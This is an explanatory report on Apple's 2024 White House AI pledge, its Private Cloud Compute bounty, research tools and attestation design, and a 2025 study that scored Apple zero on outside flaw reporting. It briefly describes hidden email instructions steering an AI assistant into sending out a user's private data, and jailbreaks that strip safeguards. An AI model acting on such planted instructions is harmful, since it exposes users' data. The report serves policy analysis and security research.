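# Apple's pledge on outside reporting of AI flaws and its Private Cloud Compute bounty

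## What Apple promised in July 2024

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises about safety, security and trust that 16 companies made to the Biden administration between July 2023 and July 2024. Apple signed last. Under the fourth promise, the third-party reporting commitment, the companies agreed to encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their AI systems. Three months after signing, Apple offered researchers up to $1 million for flaws in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too large for an iPhone or a Mac. Yet *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, gave Apple zero on this commitment. Whether that score is fair depends largely on the exact wording Apple signed, which leaves much open to interpretation.

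### Three rounds of signatures

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* named the first seven signatories on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House announcement of the second round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the pledges "an important bridge to government action". The administration was preparing an executive order and hoped legislation would follow.

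All the companies made essentially the same eight promises. On safety, they would test their models by red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and share what they learned about risks. On security, they would protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models and reward outsiders who report flaws. On trust, they would mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

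Apple joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments on 26 July 2024, more than ten months after the second round of signings. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) covers the signing in one sentence, near the top of a long list of federal agencies' actions under the executive order.

Apple signed the commitment a month after it announced Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, in June 2024. *Apple Joins Voluntary U.S. Government Commitment to AI Safety* (Crouse, 2024) reported that users would have to wait until October for the features. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, told Tech Brew for *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House's AI commitments* that the signature was "a natural outgrowth" of the June launch. Axios's *Apple signs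 onto White House's voluntary AI safety pledge* (2024) also tied it to the plan to put AI into the iPhone, which would give Apple more responsibility for people's privacy. Engadget's *Apple agrees to stick by Biden administration's voluntary AI safeguards* speculated, without attributing the idea to Apple, that the company may have hoped to ward off regulators.

### The third-party reporting commitment, clause by clause

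The White House published two versions of the full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) and *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023). The fourth commitment is identical in both. It is headed "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" and begins by acknowledging that AI systems may still have weaknesses after thorough red-teaming.

Companies can keep the one-sentence promise in two ways. They can set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for "systems within scope" to reward the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", or they can "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs".

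A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws privately. Responsible disclosure is the accompanying practice of telling the company first and not publishing until it has had time to fix the flaw. The company gets a head start on attackers, and the finder gets money, usually public credit, and some assurance that the company wanted the help. That assurance is important. Wang and colleagues cite Longpre and others, who argued in 2024 that AI companies' policies suppress outside reporting because researchers without a promise of legal protection have reason to fear reprisal.

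Bounties were first developed for security flaws, which let an attacker gain data or control that the system should deny. An example is a bug that lets a stranger read another user's request from a server's memory. A model-behaviour flaw is a harmful, false or manipulable output of an AI model, whether or not anyone has broken into a computer. For example, a chatbot might give dangerous medical advice or drop its safeguards when a user rephrases a question. Companies find it easier to pay for reports of security flaws because an engineer can usually reproduce the flaw, patch it and confirm that the patch works. A model may answer the same question differently each time, there is often no single line of code to correct, and people can disagree about whether an answer was harmful. Some attacks involve both kinds of flaw, as when hidden instructions in an email lead an AI assistant to send out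 the user's private data.

"Unsafe behaviors" clearly covers flaws in how a model behaves, but the phrase appears only in the first option. A company that already has a bug bounty, as Apple did, could choose the second option and argue that it only has to add AI systems to the bounty's usual terms. Two parts of the commitment weigh against that reading. Its heading refers to "issues and vulnerabilities", which is wider than vulnerabilities alone, and its text mentions weaknesses that red-teaming misses, and red-teamers look for bad behaviour as well as break-ins. But when the White House restated the promise in plain words for its September announcement, it mentioned only "vulnerabilities in their AI systems". Neither version of the full text defines "AI system", so it is unclear whether the term includes the servers that run a model.

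### Which of Apple's models the pledge covers

The scope clause that opens both texts did change between July and September. Where the commitments mention particular models, the clause limits them to generative models more powerful than a baseline. In July 2023 the baseline was the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted at the time that the pledge therefore did not apply to systems as capable as GPT-4 or less capable (CNAS, 2023). In September the baseline became "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The September text also has a new preamble, under which companies' responsibilities vary with their roles in AI development and their handling of risk varies with what each system can do.

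The difference is large for Apple, which under the July clause would probably have had no model in scope in 2024 or for some time after. Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), gives its server model a score of 80.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 85.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The gap was wider on a multilingual version of the test, at 74.6% to 84.0%. GPT-4o was already on the market when Apple signed, so a year later Apple was still behind the frontier of July 2024. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) reports outside tests in which the server model scored noticeably below Apple's published figures under one style of prompting and close to them under another. It trailed rival models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by a wider margin. The testers did not know how the rivals' scores had been obtained, so the size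 of that gap is uncertain, but there is little doubt that Apple's model was behind.

The September clause compares Apple's models with Apple's own earlier ones, so its scope depends on what "produced" means. By July 2024 Apple had announced its server model but had not yet released Apple Intelligence to the public. If an announced model counts as produced, the first generation of Apple Intelligence was the baseline and only stronger successors are in scope. If it doesn't, the first generation was in scope from its release. Either way, the exemption would not last if Apple kept improving its models. Apple (2026) announced a new generation of Apple Intelligence in June 2026, with some of the work running on Google's cloud, and any model in it that is stronger than Apple's 2024 models would be covered.

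The White House did not specify which version Apple signed, writing only that Apple had "signed onto the voluntary commitments". The September version is much more likely. It was the latest text, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a White House change to the scope of the commitments, not as a separate deal for eight companies. Crouse also dated the commitments to September 2023 when she reported Apple's signature, but this is weak support because she thought the White House first announced them then.

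The words "systems within scope" apply to the option of setting up new bounties or prizes. The other option, adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty, has no such limit. Read strictly, then, a company that relies on its existing bounty cannot also argue that its models are too weak to count. It could still choose the first option and argue that, with no system in scope, it had nothing to set up. That argument is legalistic, and it would mean the promise required nothing of any company behind the frontier, which may be why the White House rewrote the clause before it brought in eight such companies.

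### No deadline, no monitor, no penalty

In both 2023 rounds the White House wrote that the companies were making their commitments "immediately", but neither text sets a date by which a bounty had to exist. Apple also did not have to tell anyone what it had done. Only the sixth commitment requires companies to publish reports, and those reports cover the abilities, limits and testing of new models. Nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept their commitments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, observed at the first round, in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies*, that the administration had given no method for holding the companies to account. Wang and colleagues call the lack of any monitoring mechanism a key design flaw. In practice, outsiders did the checking. A year after the first round, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT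 Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found less evidence of progress on outside reporting than on red-teaming or watermarking.

The pledge carries no penalty of its own, but it may have some legal force. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, pointed to Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. The commission has treated companies' failure to keep certain public promises as a breach of that section. A case over the fourth commitment would be hard to win, however, because lawyers could dispute what the commitment required.

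President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The commitments were older than the order and drew no authority from it, and Wang and colleagues state that the rescission did not undo them. By their own terms, they last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. Apple's promise therefore still formally stood after January 2025, but the administration that had asked for it was gone, and the White House pages that announced it are now in an archive that nobody updates.

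### Apple's existing bounty and its account of the pledge

When Apple made its pledge, it already had the Apple Security Bounty, which it launched in 2016 for a small group of invited researchers and opened to everyone in late 2019. According to SecurityWeek, the programme initially covered only iOS and expanded to all of Apple's major software and operating systems when it opened to the public.

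Researchers were not always happy with Apple's bounty programme. The Washington Post reported in *Apple's bug bounty program prompts frustration in security community* (2021) that Apple had paid $3.7 million in 2020, while Google had paid $6.7 million and Microsoft had paid $13.6 million over a slightly later twelve months. In 2022 Apple announced a larger team, a website where researchers could file and track reports, and published criteria for the size of rewards. By then it was completing a first evaluation of nearly every report within two weeks. It had paid nearly $20 million in the two and a half years since opening the programme, or about $8 million a year, with an average of $40,000 for flaws in its products and 20 rewards above $100,000. The top award was apparently $1 million, since 9to5Mac reported in *Apple announces 'major evolution' of its Security Bounty program* that Apple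 doubled it to $2 million in 2025.

This was a serious programme for security flaws. The 2022 announcement lists reward ranges for Apple's products and for its services and infrastructure, but contains nothing about the output of AI models. The omission is unsurprising because Apple had no large generative model in public use at the time, though by July 2024 it was about to release one.

Apple has said very little about how it would keep the fourth commitment. Wang and colleagues list eight signatories, including Amazon and Salesforce, that had publicly discussed their conduct in relation to the pledges, but Apple is not one of them. Apple's clearest statement on the commitments is in its January 2025 proxy statement to shareholders, where the board opposed a proposal for a report on the company's AI data practices. Apple (2025) called itself a signatory and said that, as part of this, it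 had agreed to prioritise research on societal risks, including the protection of privacy, which is the seventh commitment. On the same page, it noted that independent experts can inspect the code on its PCC servers and promised to improve its AI tools "with the help of user feedback", but it did not mention the fourth commitment or any reward for reporting its models' errors.

Apple extended its bounty to PCC in October 2024, but it had promised to do so in June, the month before it signed the pledge, so the bounty did not begin as a response to the pledge. In *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the servers, Apple said it would reward "important research findings" through the Apple Security Bounty so that outsiders could test its claims about privacy.

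## How Apple opened Private Cloud Compute to researchers in October 2024

Encryption alone cannot keep an AI request private. A messaging service can pass on a message without decrypting it, but a server that summarises an email has to read the email. Apple therefore set out to build servers that could process a request without keeping it or exposing it to anyone, including Apple staff. It also promised that outsiders could inspect the software and confirm that the servers were running it, which ordinary cloud services do not offer.

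### One request, from the iPhone to a PCC node and back

When someone asks an iPhone to summarise a long email, software on the phone first decides whether the phone's own, smaller model can do the job. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, which reverse-engineered Apple's client software, found that proofreading stayed on the device while summaries went to PCC. The user isn't told which was chosen, and no setting keeps every request on the device.

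The phone assembles a request from the prompt, the name of the chosen model and the settings for running it. It also has to prove that it is allowed to use PCC, without revealing whose phone it is. Apple uses blind signatures for this, in which a server signs a token without seeing its contents. The server can later recognise its own signature but cannot tell which user received the token. The phone gets a long-lived token this way, exchanges it for a batch of single-use tokens, and attaches one to each request.

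Next the phone requests a server. A load balancer, the machine that spreads work across a data centre, replies with a short list of PCC nodes (individual servers) that are probably free. The load balancer is outside the trust boundary, the line inside which Apple promises to protect user data. It never has the keys to the request or the user's identity.

Before sending anything, the phone checks each node's attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software the node is running. The attestation contains measurements, digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the code. The phone confirms that the node has a valid certificate, which Apple issues for keys rooted in the node's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's chips. It then looks for the measurements in the transparency log, a public, append-only record of PCC software releases. If they match a release in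 the log, the phone encrypts the request so that the node can open it; otherwise, it sends the node nothing. Apple cannot remove an entry from the log without detection, so in principle, if it ran a special version of the software to spy on users, it would either leave a public trace or lose access to their requests.

The encrypted request then passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. This works only if the relay company and Apple do not combine their information. Because the phone encrypts each request for only a few nodes, an attacker who broke into one node could read only a small share of the traffic. The load balancer also cannot steer a particular person's requests to that node.

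Once the node has decrypted the email, the user depends on the node's software to delete it, because no cryptographic protocol can force a computer to do so. Apple described several protections. The program that runs the model deletes the request when it finishes, and the node periodically recycles the memory it used. The Secure Enclave encrypts the node's storage with random keys and replaces them at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable. The node runs only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can load more code while it is running. Apple's description of PCC in an audit report by the accounting firm EY (2026) adds that a node enters a restricted mode, which blocks debugging and administrative commands, before it handles user data.

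Logs are a common way for private data to leak from a well-protected server. An engineer fixing an outage may accidentally record thousands of requests. Apple built Private Cloud Compute without the general-purpose logging system and remote login tools that data centres normally use. Only records whose format Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave a node, and a program called splunkloggingd filters them on the way out.

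### The guide, the source code and the virtual machine

Apple gave outside auditors and some security researchers early access in the weeks after it announced PCC. On 24 October 2024 it opened the same material to everyone. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announced three resources along with the bounty. The first was the Security Guide, a technical manual explaining how attestation works, how requests reach a node anonymously and how the design should hold up under various attacks.

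Apple also published the source code of some components that matter most for privacy:

- CloudAttestation builds and checks the nodes' attestations.
- Thimble includes the program on the user's device that refuses to deal with unlisted software.
- splunkloggingd is the log filter.
- srd_tools contains the tools for the virtual machine.

Apple offered the code under a limited-use licence, not an open-source one. Its notes for the repository, which Ecosyste.ms' *Private Cloud Compute (PCC)* reproduces, restrict use of the code to security research and verification. For the rest of the system, researchers have to work from binaries, the machine-readable files that the servers run. Apple promised in June 2024 to publish the binaries for every production release within 90 days of the release's entry in the log, or sooner if the relevant software update came out first. A release could therefore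 handle users' requests for up to three months before outsiders could examine it.

The third resource, the Virtual Research Environment (VRE), runs the PCC node software in a virtual machine on a Mac. It was the first such environment for any Apple platform, and it marked a change in Apple's attitude. The Stack's *Apple opens up new Private Cloud for security researchers* notes that Apple had sued Corellium, a company that sold researchers a simulated iPhone. An appeals court sided with Corellium on fair use in May 2023, and the two companies settled that December.

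The VRE needed a Mac with Apple silicon, at least 16 GB of memory and a preview version of macOS. A researcher can use it to list the PCC releases, check that the transparency log is consistent and download the binaries for each release. These steps test whether Apple has published what it said it would. The researcher can then start a release in the virtual machine, send it prompts and watch how it handles them. The researcher can also change the software and attach a debugger, which is not possible on real nodes. For example, someone who suspects that the log filter lets prompts through can test it with difficult inputs and read the output.

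Most of the software in the VRE is identical to that on a real node. Apple adapted the boot process and the kernel (the core of the operating system) to run in a virtual machine. The Secure Enclave is also virtual, but Apple had never before offered researchers any way to study that component. Apple also supplied demonstration models in place of the ones that handle users' requests.

### What Apple offered to pay

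In its October announcement, Apple set five maximum rewards and described them as comparable to those for the iPhone's operating system. The examples below are illustrative and do not come from Apple.

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attack: running any code with any entitlements | $1,000,000 | A stranger sends a malformed request that makes a node run the stranger's own program, with whatever permissions it needs. |
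| Remote attack: access to a user's request data, or sensitive information about the requests, outside the trust boundary | $250,000 | An attacker on the internet sends requests to PCC and gets back parts of someone else's email. |
| Attack from a privileged network position: obtaining, outside the trust boundary, what a user sent or other sensitive details about that user | $150,000 | Someone who controls a load balancer tricks phones into encrypting their requests with the wrong key, then reads them. |
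| Attack from a privileged network position: running unattested code | $100,000 | An intruder in the data centre's network gets a node to run a program that its attestation leaves out. |
| Accidental or unexpected disclosure through a deployment or configuration mistake | $50,000 | A wrong setting in the log filter lets pieces of prompts out in error reports. |

Entitlements are permissions that Apple's operating systems attach to a program, such as the right to read certain files. The first reward is four times the second because an attacker who could choose entitlements freely could get around many of the barriers inside a node. An attacker in a privileged network position already controls part of the network carrying the requests. Few people could get that far, so Apple paid less for such attacks than for ones that anyone on the internet could try.

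These amounts are maximums, and Apple said it would judge each report by its quality, the proof that an attack works and the effect on users. It also promised to consider "any security issue that has a significant impact to PCC", even one outside the published categories. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one researcher has since received $150,000 for a PCC flaw. But the promise covers only security issues. If the model invented a fact in an email summary while the servers worked as designed, the error would match none of the five rows.

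### What researchers cannot check from a Mac

The VRE provides good evidence about PCC's software but weak evidence about its hardware. Researchers cannot use a virtual Secure Enclave to check whether someone tampered with a real chip at the factory, or whether the keys in it are as hard to extract as Apple claims. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, calls PCC's guarantees questionable because they depend on Apple's own chip. Apple both runs the service and makes the chip used to verify it. This objection does not show that anything is wrong with the chip, but researchers cannot settle it by examining software.

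Outsiders also have to take much of Apple's data-centre practice on trust, because researchers cannot check it from home. Apple says that it photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, fits a tamper switch and inspects the machine again on arrival, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process.

Even for software, the published version may differ from what runs. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* pointed out that PCC lacks reproducible builds, so outsiders cannot compile the source code into exactly the files Apple ships. They have to analyse the binaries instead, and Apple has stripped out the labels that would make those easier to read. The same team tested the live service and found that the servers skipped a check on users' credentials that appears in the published source, though this did not let anyone use PCC without a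 valid token. Settings may explain the difference, since a 2026 contents list of the Security Guide, captured by the document-tracking site ConductAtlas, includes a chapter on node properties that can change at runtime.

Attestation has a more basic limit, which is that it establishes which program a server is running but not whether the program behaves well. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated this with two small servers that processed photographs. Both programs were in a simulated transparency log, both passed the client's checks, and they returned identical images for all 27 test photographs. One of them also secretly performed a step of machine-learning training on each photograph and stored about 48 KB of the result.

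That was enough to recover the picture. In the simple network they used, the stored numbers (the gradient of a neuron's weights) equal the input *x* multiplied by a known number (the gradient of the neuron's bias), so dividing them by that number gives *x*. The reconstruction matched the 64 × 64-pixel version of the photograph almost perfectly.

Husain and Nguyen did not test PCC itself and do not allege that Apple trains on users' data. Their client accepted any program in the log, whether or not anyone had read it. On the real PCC, Apple would have to publish such a program, and a researcher with the VRE might well find the code that stored the data. The program would also need a way to get the data off the node before the next restart. The experiment is therefore more a reason to care whether skilled people inspect each release than an argument against PCC. If nobody does, a valid attestation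 is little evidence of privacy.

The production models are even harder to examine. Apple has no public interface for sending them arbitrary questions, and the team that tested the live service had to turn off some of a Mac's security protections to do so. The VRE alone lets a researcher look for ways a node could leak a prompt, but not test whether the model on the real nodes gives dangerous medical advice.

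### An audit of how servers enter service

Apple has since paid for an independent check on part of the hardware question. A SOC 3 report is an auditor's public opinion on whether a company's internal controls worked over a given period. Apple now issues one for PCC every quarter, each covering the previous twelve months. The first covers 31 July 2024 to 31 July 2025, though the auditor, EY, did not sign it until February 2026. Apple had listed four reports by July 2026, the latest covering 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. In both the first and the latest, EY concluded that the controls were effective, with "reasonable assurance", the standard wording for a high but not absolute level of confidence.

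The audit covers provisioning, the process of getting a server from the factory into service. Apple has to track who has handled each machine and confirm that its chip is genuine. A node must pass five checks before it gets the certificate that users' phones look for, and members of three separate Apple teams must take part in issuing it. The VRE cannot reproduce these steps, so without the audit, trust in the certificate would depend on Apple's word alone.

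The scope of EY's audit is narrow, however. Some PCC nodes are in buildings owned by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and EY did not test the physical security those companies provide. It gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. The audit also excludes requests that Apple Intelligence sends to ChatGPT, because they do not go through PCC. Although anyone can download the report, EY wrote it for Apple, Apple's enterprise customers and members of a programme for iPhone security researchers. According to a notice at the front, no other readers may rely on it.

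### The move to Google's data centres

PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026 Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding new tasks, such as complex reasoning and the use of software tools, would run on Google Cloud. Apple called this PCC's first extension to third-party data centres, though it had been renting space in other companies' buildings since the period of the first audit. On Google Cloud, another company also supplies the computers. InfoQ (2026) reported that the existing Apple servers would keep running in parallel.

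The models are still Apple's, with a large contribution from Google. NVIDIA, whose processors run them, says Apple and Google custom-built them with the technology behind Google's Gemini models. Apple has extended PCC to another company's data centres and to jointly developed models, but it has not announced that PCC will serve other companies' models under their own names.

The new servers combine NVIDIA and Intel processors with a Google security chip called Titan. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept, and it keeps a tamper-evident record of all the Google hardware in use. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on chips from at least two independent manufacturers. This partly answers the complaint that Apple vouches for itself. Husain and Nguyen also see a drawback, because users now have to trust the hardware, firmware and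 supply chains of several companies. Apple also acknowledged that the Google servers would reach the full set of protections only gradually, over a preview period in the summer of 2026.

Apple promised researchers the same depth of access as before, including all the binaries, public research tools and, through the Apple Security Bounty, live PCC nodes in a special research mode. Google Cloud added that the underlying software, which it developed with Apple, is open source. Access to live nodes would improve on the VRE by letting researchers work on the actual hardware. Apple planned to give the details in an update to the Security Guide later in 2026, but it is unclear whether it had delivered the tools or the live nodes by December. The contents list that ConductAtlas captured has no chapter on Google Cloud. Its entries for image generation, the analysis of home security video and an agent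 that keeps a limited amount of data between requests show how much PCC's work has grown.

The original VRE is a poor substitute in the meantime because it imitates a server with an Apple chip. The latest audit does not help either, because the period it covers ended five weeks before Apple announced the move.

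## Why a 2025 study gave Apple zero on this commitment

Jennifer Wang of Brown, Kayla Huang of Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford produced the most thorough public assessment of whether Apple kept its promise. They posted their study in August 2025 and revised it in September, and the conference version followed in October. Apple ranked last of the 16 signatories and scored zero on five of the eight commitments, including third-party reporting.

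### How the scoring worked

The commitments are too loosely worded to score directly, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators that take their wording from the White House text. One indicator, for example, is whether a company takes steps to protect children. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. A zero can therefore mean that the documents didn't show enough or that the search found none. The team ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis, and used nothing published after 31 December 2024.

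The four researchers first collected blog posts, technical reports and bounty pages by hand, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for more on each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. Two of them independently scored every pair, citing a source and a quotation for each. The two agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), and all four discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score.

Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. About half of the final scores were ones, and two people assigning ones at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement, would be roughly (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51, which statisticians usually call moderate agreement. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments and doubt about how they apply to each company. Apple's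 bounty raises both problems, but the published scores are the final ones, so it is unclear whether the two scorers initially disagreed about it.

### Apple's four points

Apple earned 4 points out of 30, or 13.3%. The average was about 53%, and OpenAI came first with 83.3%. Apple's points were for:

- belonging to a forum on AI safety standards, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium
- reporting what its models can do
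- publishing research on AI safety
- advancing privacy, through its published research and through Private Cloud Compute

All 16 companies earned the first two, so only the research and privacy points set Apple apart from anyone.

Apple nearly earned credit in several areas where it scored zero. Its technical report described red-teaming but did not name the risks it covered. Apple had said it would label AI-generated images in their metadata, but the team found no evidence that it had started. It had also published safety evaluations, including tests with adversarial prompts, but the indicator required tests for severe risks such as chemical weapons or child abuse.

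The way the study scored commitments that did not apply also put Apple at a disadvantage. Companies whose main models produce no audio or images received all four watermarking points by default, while Apple, which has audio and image features, received none. Apple would still be last without the watermarking commitment, with 4 points out of 26 (15.4%) compared with 7 (26.9%) for the next-lowest companies.

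### The reason recorded for the zero

Wang and colleagues turned the third-party reporting commitment into two indicators, one for each way of keeping it.

To earn the point on the new-bounty indicator, a company must have established a bounty, contest or prize that rewards people for disclosing "model vulnerabilities and safety issues". The scheme must cover the company's flagship model or AI system and be open to outsiders, and the public must be able to find out how it works. A company-wide bug bounty does not count.

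The existing-bounty indicator measures whether a company has expanded its bug bounty to include AI systems. The scoring guide's two examples are covering more components of the company's flagship model and adding categories of vulnerability.

Apple's entry gives the same reason under both indicators. Apple had expanded its bug bounty to its "compute system", but "this bounty does not include AI systems". The entry cites Apple's announcement of the PCC rewards, published on 24 October 2024, more than two months before the cutoff. The team had therefore seen the programme and gave Apple zero because it judged that AI systems were outside the programme's scope.

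Where an indicator concerns a particular model or system, the study scores each company on its flagship. For companies that generally do not build models, the flagship is a product, such as Palantir's AIP platform. The study had already chosen the Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models as Apple's flagship, so it was likely to treat a bounty on the servers that run those models as a bounty on something else.

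### What earned other companies their points

The entries for other signatories show where the team drew the line.

| Company | New bounty | AI in existing bounty | Reason recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | Ran an invite-only bounty for model safety issues and expanded it to universal jailbreaks |
| Google | 0 | 1 | Extended its existing bounty to attacks specific to generative AI |
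| Adobe | 0 | 1 | Extended its existing bounty to Firefly, its image generator, and to its Content Credentials |
| Meta | 0 | 1 | Included its large language models in a bounty for privacy and security issues |
| Amazon | 0 | 1 | Accepted generative AI submissions in its vulnerability research programme |
| Inflection | 1 | 0 | Started a closed pilot bounty, having had no bounty before |
| Salesforce | 0 | 0 | Had a bounty aimed at AI-powered cyber threats but did not specify that it covered its own AI |
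| Apple | 0 | 0 | Extended its existing bounty to its compute system only |

The closest comparisons are Google and Adobe, which, like Apple, extended bounties they already had. The team gave each company the point for an existing bounty but not the point for a new one, because an extension is not a new programme. If the team had counted Apple's extension and scored it the same way, Apple would have received one point at most.

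Anthropic scored higher with a different kind of programme. It paid for universal jailbreaks (methods that get a model to drop its safeguards on many subjects at once), which are the sort of "unsafe behaviors" that the White House had mentioned. The team was also generous, since both of Anthropic's points rest on the same announcement.

Meta's point is harder to justify. Its bounty, like Apple's, was for privacy and security issues, but it earned the point because it let researchers report on Meta's language models. A company evidently could satisfy the existing-bounty indicator without paying for reports of harmful or false outputs. Apple's problem on that indicator was therefore that its bounty named the servers and not the models.

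Salesforce had publicly cited its bounty as proof that it was keeping the commitment, but the team gave it no point because the company never specified that its own AI systems were in scope. Cohere also got no point for an invite-only bounty that it had published too little about. Apple didn't have this problem, since its announcement lists what it will pay for and how much.

The White House joined the two ways of keeping the promise with "or", but the study awards a separate point for each. A company that fully complied by extending its old bounty would therefore score 50%, as if it had kept only half the promise. If either point is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the commitment and eight, including Apple, did not. A single point would move Apple into the first group.

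### Is Private Cloud Compute an AI system?

The case for the zero is that the commitment gives unsafe behaviour as its example of a weakness, while Apple pays PCC rewards only for security flaws. The reward terms would need hardly any rewriting if the same servers stored photographs instead of running AI models.

The team gave Apple zero on bounties because it distinguished between models and the computers around them, and it made the same distinction when scoring the weight-security commitment. It gave Apple no credit there because PCC "does not address model weight security", and it denied Cohere a point because protecting access to cloud infrastructure is not the same as protecting access to a model's weights.

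One argument against the zero is that the commitment refers to "AI systems", not models. The White House text distinguishes the two elsewhere: the red-teaming commitment covers "models or systems", and the reporting commitment covers "model or system capabilities". PCC exists to run Apple's server models, and in ordinary English, servers built to run AI models, together with those models, are an AI system.

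The rewards are also more relevant to the AI than the phrase "compute system" suggests. Apple named malicious user requests as one of the main threats it wanted researchers to study. A prompt designed to make the software around the model misbehave could therefore earn a reward if it gave the attacker unauthorised access. An attacker who could run any code on a node might also be able to change the answers users receive, although Apple does not discuss this in its announcement.

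The study's privacy score somewhat helps Apple's case. A company could earn that point only if its efforts concerned either how language models generate text from prompts or the storage of user data. Apple earned it partly for having "created Private Cloud Compute designed for private AI processing". Wang and colleagues thus counted PCC as AI-related work under one commitment and as not including AI systems under another. The two entries can be consistent, since a company can protect the privacy of AI users without inviting reports about its AI, but they make the flat statement that the bounty "does not include AI systems" harder to defend.

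The White House text does not settle the matter, but its phrase "AI systems' decision-making processes" makes sense only if the model is part of the system. On that reading, Apple's bounty covered most of an AI system but not the model, which makes the decisions.

The zero on the new-bounty indicator is sound, because Apple extended a company-wide programme and did not offer to pay for safety issues in its models. The zero on the existing-bounty indicator is much more doubtful. Meta earned that point with a bounty for privacy and security issues, and the commitment allows companies to use their existing bug bounties, which have traditionally paid for security flaws. One point out of two would probably have been fairer, though Apple would have earned it more for meeting the commitment's wording than its purpose.

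### What another point would change

The 16 companies earned 11 of the 32 available points for third-party reporting, an average of 34.4%. Only weight security had a lower average. One point for Apple would raise the third-party reporting average to 37.5% and reduce the number of companies with a score of zero from eight to seven.

| Apple's points for third-party reporting | Score on this commitment | Overall score |
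|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 0% | 4 of 30 (13.3%) |
| 1 | 50% | 5 of 30 (16.7%) |
| 2 | 100% | 6 of 30 (20.0%) |

Apple would be last in every case, because the next-lowest companies scored 36.7% and it would have needed seven more points to match them. The dispute over PCC therefore matters for judging whether Apple kept this promise, but it doesn't change Apple's overall ranking.

### How much weight the zero can bear

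Yes-or-no scoring fits Apple's case poorly because a company that offered $1 million for flaws in its AI servers gets the same score as one that offered nothing. IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI have the same two zeros as Apple, with a note that the team found no relevant evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that binary items can be "reductive", but they published the reason for every score, so readers can at least see the difference.

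Relying on public evidence is less of a problem for this commitment than for some others. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its model weights, but a bounty that researchers haven't heard of will attract few reports. Apple could have been paying a few invited people to report flaws in its models' behaviour. Its technical report mentions outside participants in red-teaming, but a company chooses its red-teamers, and the commitment is about encouraging reports from third parties more generally.

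The study may also have applied its cutoff less strictly than stated. It cites a web page for Amazon's bounty that the team accessed in May 2025, almost five months after the evidence window closed. Amazon may well have had the same terms in 2024, so this is a small reason for caution about one comparison, not evidence of a wrong score.

Apple also had only five months between signing in July 2024 and the cutoff, while every other company had more than 15. Wang and colleagues mention this in a footnote but did not adjust the scores. The shorter period may well have lost Apple points for work it had announced but not finished, such as the labels on AI-generated images. It is a weak excuse for leaving harmful model outputs out of the bounty, because Apple launched the bounty within those five months and chose what it would cover. Adding a category for them would have taken some thought about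 what to pay for, but Apple already had the reporting website, the staff and the payment system.

Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making such commitments, companies publish a report on what they did about each one. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its actions alongside its promises. Apple's six months would have ended in January 2025, and it could have used a similar page to explain whether it regarded the PCC bounty as its answer to the fourth commitment.

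Apple does not appear to have responded publicly to the study, nor does the team appear to have rescored the company since. The September revision and the conference version both kept the December 2024 cutoff, so the zero does not reflect any later changes to Apple's bounty.

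## What researchers found and how the bounty changed, 2025 to 2026

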